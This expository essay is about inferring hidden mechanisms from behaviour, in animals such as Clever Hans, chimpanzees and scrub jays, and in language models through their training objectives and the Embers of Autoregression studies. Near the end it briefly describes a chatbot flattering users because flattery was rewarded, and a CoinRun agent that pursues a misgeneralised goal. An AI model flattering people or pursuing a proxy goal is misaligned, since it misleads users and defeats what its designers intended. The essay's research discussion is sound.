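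The example of the anti-rational chess player is partly a trick with signs. Engineers often describe a system as minimising a quantity when they could equally say that it maximises the negative of that quantity, and both descriptions fit the same machine. If the two chess players differ only in how we label the numbers inside them, there may be no fact about which label is right. But less extreme cases matter a good deal. Someone who keeps smoking may enjoy it and think it worth the risk, or may want to stop but lack the self-control. Both accounts can fit years of behaviour, yet a machine meant to help would offer cigarettes on the first account and support in quitting on the second. We ordinarily decide between them by asking the person, and by assuming that people's considered statements about what they want are usually a better guide than their habits. That assumption is reasonable, but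 we could not establish it just by watching people smoke.

### Choosing between hypotheses that fit

None of these results says how likely the rival hypotheses are. Suppose that two hypotheses, *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub>, give the same probability to everything an observer has seen, *E*. By the rules of probability,

*P*(*H*<sub>1</sub> | *E*) / *P*(*H*<sub>2</sub> | *E*) = *P*(*H*<sub>1</sub>) / *P*(*H*<sub>2</sub>)

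When two hypotheses predict the same behaviour equally well, observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative odds. If one was a thousand times as likely as the other beforehand, it still is. A cash register built to fail after counting to a million would fit a shopkeeper's experience as well as a normal one, but there is rarely any reason to think someone built it that way. Common descent makes two closely related sparrows likely to have similar mechanisms, even before anyone looks at their behaviour. A person and a language model have no common ancestor, although the model has learned from text that people wrote.

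Behaviour can also be strong evidence against a hypothesis. If a machine gets ten randomly chosen sums right, we can't tell whether it is the table or the column adder, but it is almost certainly not choosing at random from the 199 possible totals. The chance of getting all ten right by luck is less than one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

A difference in answers is in one way more informative than a match. Strongly equivalent systems must also be weakly equivalent, so a single lasting difference on the same input shows that two systems are not strongly equivalent. They may still follow the same method, though. A person using column addition to add two thirty-digit numbers will probably fail in their head but succeed with a pencil. Before treating an AI system's different answer as evidence that it reasons differently, a researcher has to check whether the system and the person had the same information,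 memory and time.

The most useful problems are therefore those on which the rival mechanisms should behave differently. We learn more about the two adding machines from 100 + 1 than from all 10,000 sums in the table. Psychologists who study animals cannot ask a crow or a chimpanzee how it found the answer, so they look for problems of this kind to use in signature tests.

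## Experiments on animal minds

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed able to count, add, read, recognise musical notes and name the day of the week for a given date. He answered by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to think. Hans also answered questions from other people, which made a deliberate trick unlikely.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that he began by varying what the questioner knew. He showed the horse Hans cards with numbers on them, sometimes so that nobody else could see the number. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the tests knowing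 the answers, he got 29 of 31 right.

So Hans needed something from the questioner. Von Osten thought Hans needed to hear the question, and could hear it even when someone spoke it only inwardly. But Hans did just as well when Pfungst did not ask it at all. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. In 39 of 108 tests with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Anyone who assumed that the smaller blinders had blocked his view would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

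Hans took his cues from questioners' head movements. He started tapping when they leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little at the right number. Once Pfungst understood this, he could make Hans give any answer he chose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

Hans's mistakes also fitted this explanation. He was sometimes out by one, and sometimes he began an extra tap and drew his hoof back, as if he had noticed an error. Pfungst found that this depended on when the questioner's head moved. If the signal came slightly late, Hans stopped with his hoof in the air, and if it came later still, he could no longer stop the extra tap. If he had worked out the answer, he would have known in advance which tap was the last.

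### Morgan's Canon

Ten years earlier, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule for interpreting animal behaviour, now known as Morgan's Canon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the usual reading, that a psychologist with two or more plausible explanations should prefer the one that appeals to "lower" rather than "higher" mental faculties. Although the case of Hans seems to support the Canon, Pfungst did not need it, because the two hypotheses predicted different results when the questioner did not know the answer, and he ran that test. The Canon is supposed to help when no such test is available.

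The lower explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal comes to connect one thing with another. In classical conditioning, a dog that often hears a bell before its food begins to salivate at the bell. In operant conditioning, an animal repeats actions that had good results. For example, a cat in a puzzle box tries many things until it opens the door by accident, and over many trials it learns to open the door quickly. Psychologists often contrast associative explanations with "cognitive" ones, such as the cat understanding how the latch works.

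The philosophers Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick have argued against the Canon. One objection is that "lower" is ambiguous. Psychologists have called reflexes lower than conscious thought, sensing lower than using concepts, and association lower than everything else. "Lower" could just mean "simpler", but there are several kinds of simplicity, and they can favour different explanations. Suppose a chimpanzee and a person behave alike in some social situation. It may seem simpler to credit the chimpanzee with a few learned habits than with an idea of what others are thinking. But humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor 6 to 8 million years ago, and it is simpler in another way to suppose that they inherited one mechanism from it than that evolution produced two. Sober argues that simplicity is a reason to believe an explanation only given background assumptions about the particular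 case. Fitzpatrick objects to a "blanket bias" in favour of lower explanations.

Morgan himself may have meant the Canon as a claim about how likely a hypothesis is before anyone looks at the behaviour, rather than as a rule about simplicity. Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich point out that he explicitly rejected simplicity as a way of choosing between explanations. He thought higher faculties would be rarer because they evolved from lower ones. On this reading, enough evidence can outweigh the Canon. That seems much easier to defend, but it doesn't justify choosing the lower explanation whenever the behaviour fits both. If the evidence and background knowledge leave two explanations about equally likely, a psychologist can report that instead of choosing one.

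People also defend association as the default because nearly all animals learn by it. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich argues that this defence may be partly circular. If psychologists credit association whenever it fits the data as well as causal reasoning does, each tie adds another apparent case of association, and these cases then seem to justify the practice. Others call association the "null hypothesis", but unlike a null hypothesis in statistics, the suggestion that a crow learned something by association does not specify how much a result should vary by chance.

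It is also unclear whether association is always simpler than cognition, or even a rival to it. Some associative models are now sophisticated enough to reproduce standard examples of cognitive processes. The philosopher Mike Dacey thinks "association" is a highly abstract term that could apply to many different mechanisms. An animal might learn by association that one event follows another and then use this knowledge in a plan. David Papineau and Cecilia Heyes therefore recommend seeking specific explanations of how animals do specific things, which is roughly what Pfungst did.

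One reason for caution about higher explanations is anthropomorphism, the unjustified attribution of human qualities to animals. People do this readily. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and almost all of them described the shapes in human terms, such as chasing or fighting one another. Anthropocentrism, a prior belief that humans are special, can lead people to the opposite error of denying that an animal has a capacity it does have. A rule that guards against only one of these errors will make the other more common.

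Both errors can come from a mistaken idea of how people think. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth notes that simple, unconscious and sometimes irrational processes explain more of human behaviour than people expect. The philosopher Cameron Buckner complains that critics compare animals with an inflated picture of human thought. If people usually solve a problem by habit, an animal that does the same may be solving it the way people do.

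### What chimpanzees know about what others see

The longest dispute of this kind began in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as wanting, seeing or believing to oneself and others. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a person struggling with a problem, such as reaching for food, and she tended to choose a photograph of the solution. They speculated that she understood what the person wanted. But she might have chosen the picture that best matched the scene, without thinking about the person's mind.

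Later experiments tested the narrower question of whether chimpanzees know what others can see, and the first results suggested that they do not. Chimpanzees preferred to beg for food from a person facing them rather than one with her back turned, but they showed no preference when one person had a bucket over his head and the other did not.

Brian Hare, Josep Call and their colleagues suspected that the begging tests were unnatural, because chimpanzees normally compete for food and do not expect anyone to help them find it. Their paper *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000) describes experiments in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited in rooms on either side of a third room, which held two pieces of food. The dominant animal took almost any food it could see and reach. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant animal but not from the subordinate,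 subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the piece in the open. In some trials the experimenters let the subordinate out first, so it had to choose before it could watch where its rival went.

A second set of experiments tested whether subordinates remember what a rival has seen. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) tested 33 pairs formed from 12 chimpanzees, nine of which served as subordinates. All the food was now behind barriers that hid it from the dominant animal, and the subordinate always watched the experimenters put it there. In some trials the dominant animal watched too. In others its door was closed while they hid the food, or it saw them hide the food but did not see them move it afterwards.

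Subordinates got more of the food when their rival had not seen where it ended up. In each of the two comparisons, eight of the nine animals showed a difference between conditions, all in the predicted direction. Subordinates also held back less often when the rival had seen nothing. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the dominant animal that had watched with one that had not, and subordinates took account of the change. But in a third, subordinates showed no consistent preference between a piece of food the rival had seen hidden and one it had not. Hare and colleagues attributed this failure to the changed nature of the competition.

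A failure to find the effect may be due to the set-up. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* that the original effect depended on the space in which the animals competed. But if researchers attribute every failure to the set-up and every success to understanding, no result can count against the hypothesis that chimpanzees know what others can see. An explanation for a failure therefore has to predict something new, such as which spaces will produce the effect.

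### Rules about behaviour

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk (2003) raised a more basic objection in *Chimpanzee minds*. They accept that chimpanzees form general ideas about how others behave, but deny that experiments of this sort show anything more. A chimpanzee can observe that a rival was facing some food with nothing in between, but it cannot observe the rival's seeing. It may also have learned that rivals in this position go on to take the food. If so, it already knows enough to predict what the rival will do and stay away. Adding the thought "so my rival has seen the food" does not change the prediction.

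Michael Tomasello and Call reply that this account needs a new rule for each experiment, whereas assuming that the animals understand seeing explains all the experiments. Simple arithmetic supports their reply. Suppose that an animal can use five signs to tell whether a rival has had a view of something, and that it can respond by stealing the food, waiting, hiding or giving up. If it learns a separate rule for each combination of sign and response, it needs 20 rules. If all five signs feed into one internal state, and that state guides all four responses, it needs only nine connections. It could also use a newly learned sign to guide all four responses at once.

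The arithmetic supports some shared internal state, but it does not show that the state represents seeing. It might represent a spatial fact, that there is an open line between a pair of eyes and an object. A cruder possibility, the "evil eye" hypothesis, is that chimpanzees avoid any food that a dominant animal has looked at. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a game that Juliane Kaminski and colleagues used to test this hypothesis. Two chimpanzees took turns to choose from three buckets. Both had seen one piece of food being hidden, but only the subject had seen where a second piece was hidden. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's view, subjects avoided the piece that both had seen, which was probably gone. When the subject chose first, either piece was a sensible choice. If subjects simply avoided any food the competitor had looked at,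 they would have avoided the piece that both had seen in both cases.

### The goggles test

In 1998, Heyes, a critic of claims that chimpanzees understand other minds, proposed a test that an animal relying only on rules about behaviour should fail. Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. An animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles, one see-through and one opaque to the wearer, that look the same from the outside except for the colour of the rim. It then meets two people, each wearing one pair, and can beg from either. It has never seen how people behave in these goggles, so it has no rule about what their wearers do. If it begs from the person who can see, it must be using its own experience of wearing the goggles.

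An early version with buckets instead of goggles gave negative results. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) then tried two other versions in *The goggles experiment*. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned that a mask was either opaque or see-through. An experimenter then held up a mask that looked the same and turned towards a toy. The chimpanzees looked in the right direction in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. By contrast, 18-month-old human infants had followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more when they knew that the blindfold was see-through.

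In the second version, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from either of two boxes while a person sat opposite. One box had an opaque lid, and the other had a lid of fly screen, which the chimpanzees had looked through when it was open. Once closed, the screen looked opaque to them, but the person could still see through it and would pull the food away. The chimpanzees chose the opaque lid in about 56% of trials, or 13 or 14 of the 24 trials each one had, where chance would give 12. The preference disappeared when the person left the room, and it did not grow over the trials, as it should have if the chimpanzees were learning from their successes.

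*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) combined the goggles test with a test of false belief. For example, a person has a false belief if they think a toy is still in its old place after someone moved it while they were away. The experimenters recorded where 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked during a video. Beforehand, 23 of the apes had learned that a type of barrier was opaque, and 24 had learned that they could see through it at close range. In the video, an actor watched a character dressed as an ape put an object in one of two boxes. After the actor went behind the barrier, the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The actor came back and reached out between the boxes for six seconds.

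Apes that thought the barrier was opaque should have expected the actor to search the first box, while those that had seen through it should have had no particular expectation. Roughly as predicted, the opaque group looked longer at the first box and the other group showed no clear preference. Since both groups saw the same video, the actor's behaviour cannot explain the difference. But only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those six seconds, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. The difference in looking time had a *p*-value of 0.033, so chance alone would produce a difference at least as large in about one in 30 such experiments.

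Using people as the standard is also a problem, because several teams have failed to replicate the results of this version of the looking test with human infants and adults. Human adults understand false beliefs, so an animal that fails this test may still understand them. Other kinds of test may be more reliable. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) found that apes as a group passed a test in which the subject helps a person who has a true or a false belief. One-year-old infants also pass this test.

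Even a perfect result on the goggles test would not rule out a rival explanation. An ape might learn from its own experience that the barrier blocks the line between eyes and objects, and then apply a rule it already had, that others search where they last had a clear line to the thing they want. Kano and colleagues accept this possibility. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that the version of the test Povinelli and Vonk proposed is open to their own criticism. She recommends testing whether chimpanzees look for explanations when someone behaves oddly, instead of asking them to predict what people will do. Vonk (2020) thinks the evidence on this point favours the sceptics, because chimpanzees did not appear to seek explanations.

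Another proposal is that apes and infants track something like beliefs with a fast but limited system. It could register where someone last encountered an object, but not what they took the object to be. For example, a person who sees the red side of a toy at one time and its blue side at another might think there are two toys. An animal with only the limited system should be unable to predict where that person will search. Researchers can run this test without settling what "theory of mind" means.

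*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Premack and Woodruff's question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In 2008, Call and Tomasello answered that chimpanzees have one in a broad sense but probably do not understand false beliefs. The later experiments make the claim about false beliefs less certain. The competition experiments are good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of what a rival has had a chance to see. It is still unknown how they represent this, or whether they do so the way people do.

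### Birds that hide food

Western scrub jays hide food in many places and come back for it later. If a jay has hidden worms, it avoids searching for them once they are no longer fresh. The jays therefore seem to remember what they hid, where and when. Psychologists call this episodic-like memory. They add "-like" because people also relive past events when they remember them, and jays cannot report whether they do.

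Cuttlefish also appear to keep track of what they ate, where and when. Their ancestors separated from those of jays more than 550 million years ago, so the ability probably evolved twice, perhaps because both animals depend on food that is not always available. That would be an ultimate explanation, which doesn't specify the mechanism. One animal might store a time with each memory, while another might judge a memory's age by how much it has faded. Either mechanism would let an animal stop looking for worms at the right time.

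Scrub jays steal food from one another. If another bird watches a jay hide food, the jay will often move the food later, when it is alone, which is called re-caching. It looks as if the jay knows what the other bird saw and expects it to steal. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that only jays that have stolen food themselves do this, as if they expect other birds to behave as they did.

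van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, built a computer model of a jay that re-caches without any idea of what others know. The simulated bird has a memory that fades, a preference for hiding food far from onlookers, and a level of stress. Stress makes it hide more food, or hide the same food again. The process has four steps:

1. An onlooker, especially a dominant one, causes stress while the bird is hiding food.
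2. The stressed bird moves some of its food at once, so it now remembers hiding food in places that are empty.
3. When it comes back later, alone, it searches some of those empty places and finds nothing.
4. Each failure adds to its stress, and the stress makes it re-cache.

By the last step, the simulated bird has no memory of being watched. Yet, like real jays, it re-caches more after being watched than after being alone, and more when the onlooker was dominant than when it was subordinate. It also re-caches a larger share of the food it hid near the onlooker. Because it prefers to hide food far from the onlooker, the nearer tray contains less, so more of its searches there fail.

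The match is less impressive than it sounds, because van der Vaart and colleagues tuned three of the model's parameters to fit the real birds' performance. But they also set out four testable predictions of the model. One was that any cause of stress should lead to more re-caching, even if no other bird is involved.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this on eight jays. They let the birds hide peanuts, secretly removed them all, and later gave the birds the empty tray with 40 new peanuts. In the comparison condition, the birds got back a tray in which they had never had food to hide. Finding their peanuts gone did not make the jays hide more of the new ones. They did put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray, which shows they had noticed the loss.

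In another experiment, the same jays hid peanut halves in a single tray, once while another bird watched and once in private. Marks on the peanuts distinguished the two sets. When the jays were alone again, they moved a larger share of the peanuts they had hidden while watched than of those they had hidden in private. Failed searches would have led them to move food from the tray in general, so this result is hard to explain with the model.

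The title of Thom and Clayton's paper is a little too confident. With only eight birds, the study could have missed a small effect of stress, and the robbery test measured the hiding of new food, not re-caching. The model treats the two as the same drive, but a revised model might not. The results count strongly against the original model, but they don't show that jays understand what other birds know. A jay could remember which peanuts it hid while watched and have learned to move them without thinking about the other bird's mind. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) repeated work on a related species, the Eurasian jay, and found little evidence that it responds to what another bird wants or can see.

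Re-caching could be useful even if stress causes it. If moving food reduces theft, selection could favour jays that move it because they are stressed. The behaviour would then exist because it protects food, even though no jay moves food for that purpose.

### Success tests and signature tests

Many of these disputes began with a success test, which records only whether an animal solves the problem. In the 1910s, Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees, and they eventually moved a box underneath and climbed on it. Köhler credited them with insight. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes how, decades later, Robert Epstein and B. F. Skinner set out to reproduce this and other chimpanzee experiments with pigeons. They trained the pigeons in stages and then put them in a new situation. Pigeons that had learned separately to push a box and to climb on one to peck a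 toy banana combined the two, but a success test alone would not have revealed that training.

Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, propose paying more attention to how animals fail. In a signature test, researchers look for a pattern of errors, limits, biases or timing that some mechanisms would produce and others would not. Taylor and colleagues recommend the method for machines as well as animals.

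In one experiment, New Caledonian crows can get food from a box by dropping a heavy enough object down a tube to collapse the platform that holds the food. Some crows drop a stone down the tube without being taught, so they appear to understand force. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* describes a signature test of that explanation, in which a crow that understands force should choose a heavy object over a light one. The paper also considers other explanations. The crow may have learned that touching the platform with its beak brings food, and extended this to touching it with other objects. Or it may use the object as a tool to reach further, and let go when it turns out to be too short.

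| What the crow may be doing | Success test: does it get the food with a stone? | Signature test: does it prefer heavy objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Using an understanding of force | Yes | Yes |
| Making something touch the platform | Yes | No |
| Reaching with a tool, then dropping it | Yes | No |

The crows paid no attention to weight when they first began dropping objects. This is evidence that they did not understand force, and the success test could not provide such evidence. Distinguishing between the other two explanations would require a further test.

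The difference between the two kinds of test can be put in terms of probability. If *S* is the result of a test, the odds between two hypotheses change according to

*P*(*H*<sub>1</sub> | *S*) / *P*(*H*<sub>2</sub> | *S*) = [*P*(*S* | *H*<sub>1</sub>) / *P*(*S* | *H*<sub>2</sub>)] × [*P*(*H*<sub>1</sub>) / *P*(*H*<sub>2</sub>)]

A success that both mechanisms would produce equally often leaves the odds unchanged, as with the table and the column adder. But if the first mechanism would produce a certain error 90% of the time and the second only 30%, seeing that error triples the odds in favour of the first. Three such errors would multiply the odds by 27, provided that each is independent of the others under both hypotheses. If all three have the same cause, the second and third may add almost no evidence.

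A signature that an animal shares with people therefore supports the claim that they use the same mechanism, but doesn't prove it. The calculation compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought of, and a third mechanism might produce the same error. Some signatures could also come from many different mechanisms. People confuse 8 objects with 9 more often than they confuse 2 with 9. A kitchen scale with a shaky needle would make the same error when weighing identical objects, because any noisy measurement is more likely to confuse quantities that are close together. An animal that makes this error is probably estimating the number of objects rather than counting them one by one. To find out whether it estimates as people do, an experimenter would need an error that human estimation produces and other noisy methods don't.

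## What a training objective explains about an AI system

The developers of a language model know its training objective exactly because they wrote it, whereas biologists have to reconstruct the selection that shaped a jay's behaviour. Ku and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the objective, one of the few things people understand well about such a system, to predict its behaviour. Their proposal relies on the analogy between training and natural selection.

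*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applies Tinbergen's four questions to machines, but it classifies training differently from this analogy.

| Tinbergen's question | What it covers in a machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | The algorithm and the conditions that trigger it | How a poker program evaluates the possible continuations of a hand |
| Ontogeny | Engineering choices, training data and the machine's own experience | A trading program learns peculiar short-term strategies from the market's feedback |
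| Survival value | The uses that make a machine more or less common | Rival firms copy a trading strategy that makes money |
| Evolution | Earlier designs that later machines inherit | Early choices about microprocessors still influence computers |

On this mapping, training is part of the individual's development, so it is a proximate explanation. Selection happens afterwards, when people copy, buy or abandon the finished machine. For example, a social media site that does not maximise its users' engagement may go out of business, and its algorithms will disappear with it.

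Training can reasonably be classed with learning, because it changes one individual through its experience, or with selection, because it keeps changes because of their effect on a score. The cat in the puzzle box is similar, since it learns by repeating whatever opened the door. If a chatbot flatters people, one explanation is that flattering answers scored well in training, and another is that the company kept the version its customers liked. Both explain why the behaviour exists, but not how the network produces it.

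### Where the parallel breaks

Natural selection needs a population of variants. Training usually works on a single network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. For each weight *w*, an algorithm calculates how a small change would affect the network's error *L*, and then makes the change

*w* → *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. It changes all the weights together, so nothing has to wait for a lucky mutation.

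Training is sensitive to mechanism in a way that the simple formula for selection is not. Suppose one network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w* = 1, and another multiplies it by *a* = 4 and then by *b* = ¼. Both return the input unchanged, so they make the same errors. But if both take one small training step on the same example, the product *ab* changes by *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>, or about 16, times as much as *w* does. Two networks that behave identically can therefore behave differently after the same training step. Evolution is also somewhat sensitive to mechanism, since the way a stickleback's pelvis develops affects which new variants arise.

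The training data are another difference. A warbler's ancestors had to survive winters, whereas a language model learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that the writers had aims, and that a model that captured those aims could predict their text better. So a model might come to resemble people without sharing their ancestry or having faced the problems their ancestors faced. How far the resemblance goes is uncertain, because text records people's conclusions and some of their reasoning steps, but not the processes in their brains.

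Unlike natural selection, algorithms also have designers with an objective in mind, as Rahwan and colleagues note. They add that a software update can spread a single improvement to millions of cars at once. The training objective can be wrong, because it can differ from what the designer intended. If a company wants correct answers but rewards answers that its raters like, the ultimate explanation of the model's behaviour has to include the raters' preferences, whatever the company intended.

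Finally, most current models have been trained on several objectives, one after another. After learning to predict text, they learn to imitate good responses to instructions, then to produce answers that people prefer, and often to solve problems with checkable answers. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that store the model's knowledge and skills, rather than just adding a removable filter. Hussain and colleagues wrote in 2025 that prediction still took up the vast majority of the data and computing power. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, however, the scale of later training increased substantially during 2025, and the company expected it to keep growing. An explanation that mentions only next-word prediction therefore leaves out a growing part of a model's training.

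### Predicting errors from the objective

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the main attempt to derive a language model's behaviour from its objective. "Autoregression" is the technical name for next-word prediction. The approach comes partly from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and depend on finding them again, so one would expect them to have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Experiments have confirmed this. McCoy and colleagues asked what one would similarly expect of a system adapted to predicting text from the internet.

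They predicted that it would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They also expected it to do better when the question is a likely piece of text, but by a smaller margin.

The prediction about answers comes from Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable output for a given input means choosing the one for which

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

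is largest. The first factor is how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how common the output is in general. Consider a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Only one message fits a given coded text, so the first factor is zero for every other message, and the second should make no difference. But a trained network has only an estimate of the first factor. Suppose that by its estimate the coded letters fit the true message 50 times better than they fit some rival message, but the rival is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. The rival then wins by 20 to 1.

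To test this, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less likely set by replacing some words with unexpected ones of the same length, and a third, even less likely set by shuffling the words in those altered sentences. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly decoded 51% of the likely messages and 13% of the least likely. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if not. Ku and colleagues report an even larger gap in counting. GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

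How common a task was also mattered. People on internet forums use the 13-place cipher to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common online as the 2-place cipher. GPT-4 did much better on the 13-place cipher, although the 2-place cipher is no harder. It was also more reliable at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

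These results serve as a signature test. A system that only moved each letter back the right number of places would be equally accurate on any message, and its mistakes would be wrong letters rather than fluent sentences. In one example with a 12-place cipher, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". So GPT-4 was not relying on the letter-by-letter method alone.

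It is harder to say what GPT-4 was doing instead. McCoy and colleagues claim that the network should behave somewhat as if it calculated the two factors in Bayes' rule, but they explicitly do not claim that it calculates them. In Marr's terms, their analysis is at the computational level. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that a later model, GPT-4o, did better with a 3-place cipher than with other shifts, and better with hidden English words than with hidden nonsense words. It attributes the advantage of the 3-place cipher to the many examples of that cipher on the web. A network would do better on familiar material whether it had practised more on that material or was biased towards familiar answers. People show this bias too, since those who proofread their own writing often see the word they expected instead of the one on the page.

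GPT-4 was not specially trained to reason, and McCoy and colleagues had left later stages of training out of their analysis. Reasoning models were therefore a good test of the approach. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (adjusting a model to earn more reward) to work through problems before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, on some of the same tasks. It did far better than earlier models on rare tasks. It scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words, which are common, and 99.9% on acronyms made from the second letters, which are rare. But its accuracy on the 13-place cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

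Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. o1 had sorted words about equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. When every word began with *i*, so that o1 had to compare later letters, it did substantially better at alphabetical order. They also counted the tokens o1 produced while working towards an answer. o1 used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right.

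McCoy and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training in reasoning and the remaining pattern to next-word prediction. An account with two causes could explain any score after the fact if researchers credited every success to one and every failure to the other. The prediction that o1 would do better on the likely messages is less open to this objection. It proved correct, but o1 could have done equally well on both kinds or better on the unlikely ones.

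GPT-4 and o1 are old models, and their scores don't show what current models can do. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of these tasks would be harder for language models than others, not that the models couldn't do them. To test whether a current model still has this pattern, researchers would need problems hard enough for it to make mistakes, or a measure of effort such as the number of tokens it uses.

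### "It only predicts the next word"

People often argue that a language model does not reason because it only predicts the next word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, quote David Leslie's version, that such models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence".

The argument moves from a fact about the objective to a claim about the mechanism by using "prediction" in two senses. The word first refers to the task of giving a high probability to the next word, and then to a kind of process, something like looking up which words usually follow which. But the objective rewards the right token, such as "42" after "17 + 25 =", however the network arrives at it. To conclude that the network isn't reasoning, one would need evidence that it doesn't work out the answer.

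Hussain and colleagues make the same point with a joke. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, so by the same logic people are "just next-child producers" and cannot think. They admit that the two cases differ, since our ancestors may have lived in a richer environment than a collection of text, for instance, and had to compete for resources. The joke still shows that a simple objective need not produce a simple system. It doesn't show that language models reason, because bacteria have been under the same pressure to reproduce for billions of years and do so without reasoning.

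The premise is also out of date, since most current models have had other training as well. These models still produce one token at a time, as a person typing a proof produces one character at a time, but this describes the form of the output and doesn't determine how much a system can do. In one of Lin's examples, GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Lin still holds that these models lack humanlike understanding.

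A training objective is better treated as evidence about a system's mechanism than as a description of it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that knowing what problem a system solves narrows the search for the procedure it uses. Text contains many shallow regularities, such as common phrases and popular numbers, and the prediction objective rewards a network for exploiting them all. We should therefore expect a network trained only on prediction to use many shallow methods, and to acquire a general one mainly where the shallow ones fail.

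Training on prediction may put only weak pressure on a network to learn a general method. The error on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a hard sum, and that a shallow method gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 while a general method gives it 0.9. The general method reduces the error on those tokens from about 4.6 to 0.1, but the average error over all tokens by only 0.0000045. If a later stage of training consists of hard sums and rewards only correct answers, the same change raises the reward from 1% of the maximum to 90%.

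Other facts favour general methods even in the first stage. A network has limited storage, and a table of sums grows much faster than a procedure for adding. Much of the text contains explanations in which people set out their steps, and a network that could follow those steps would predict the next one better.

So the objective makes some mechanisms more likely than others, and if a model was trained only to predict text, we have good reason to suspect shallow ones. *Embers of Autoregression* is the best support for that suspicion, because its predictions could have failed. But the objective gives us reason to expect a mixture of methods, and we cannot infer from it which method a particular model uses on a particular problem. The case for shallow mechanisms is weaker still for models that have since been trained extensively to get answers right.

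### What a rewarded system learns to want

The objective does not determine what a system is trying to achieve, either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. A program continually generated new levels, so the network could not memorise a route, but the coin was always at the far right.

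When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network had apparently learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They compare it with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

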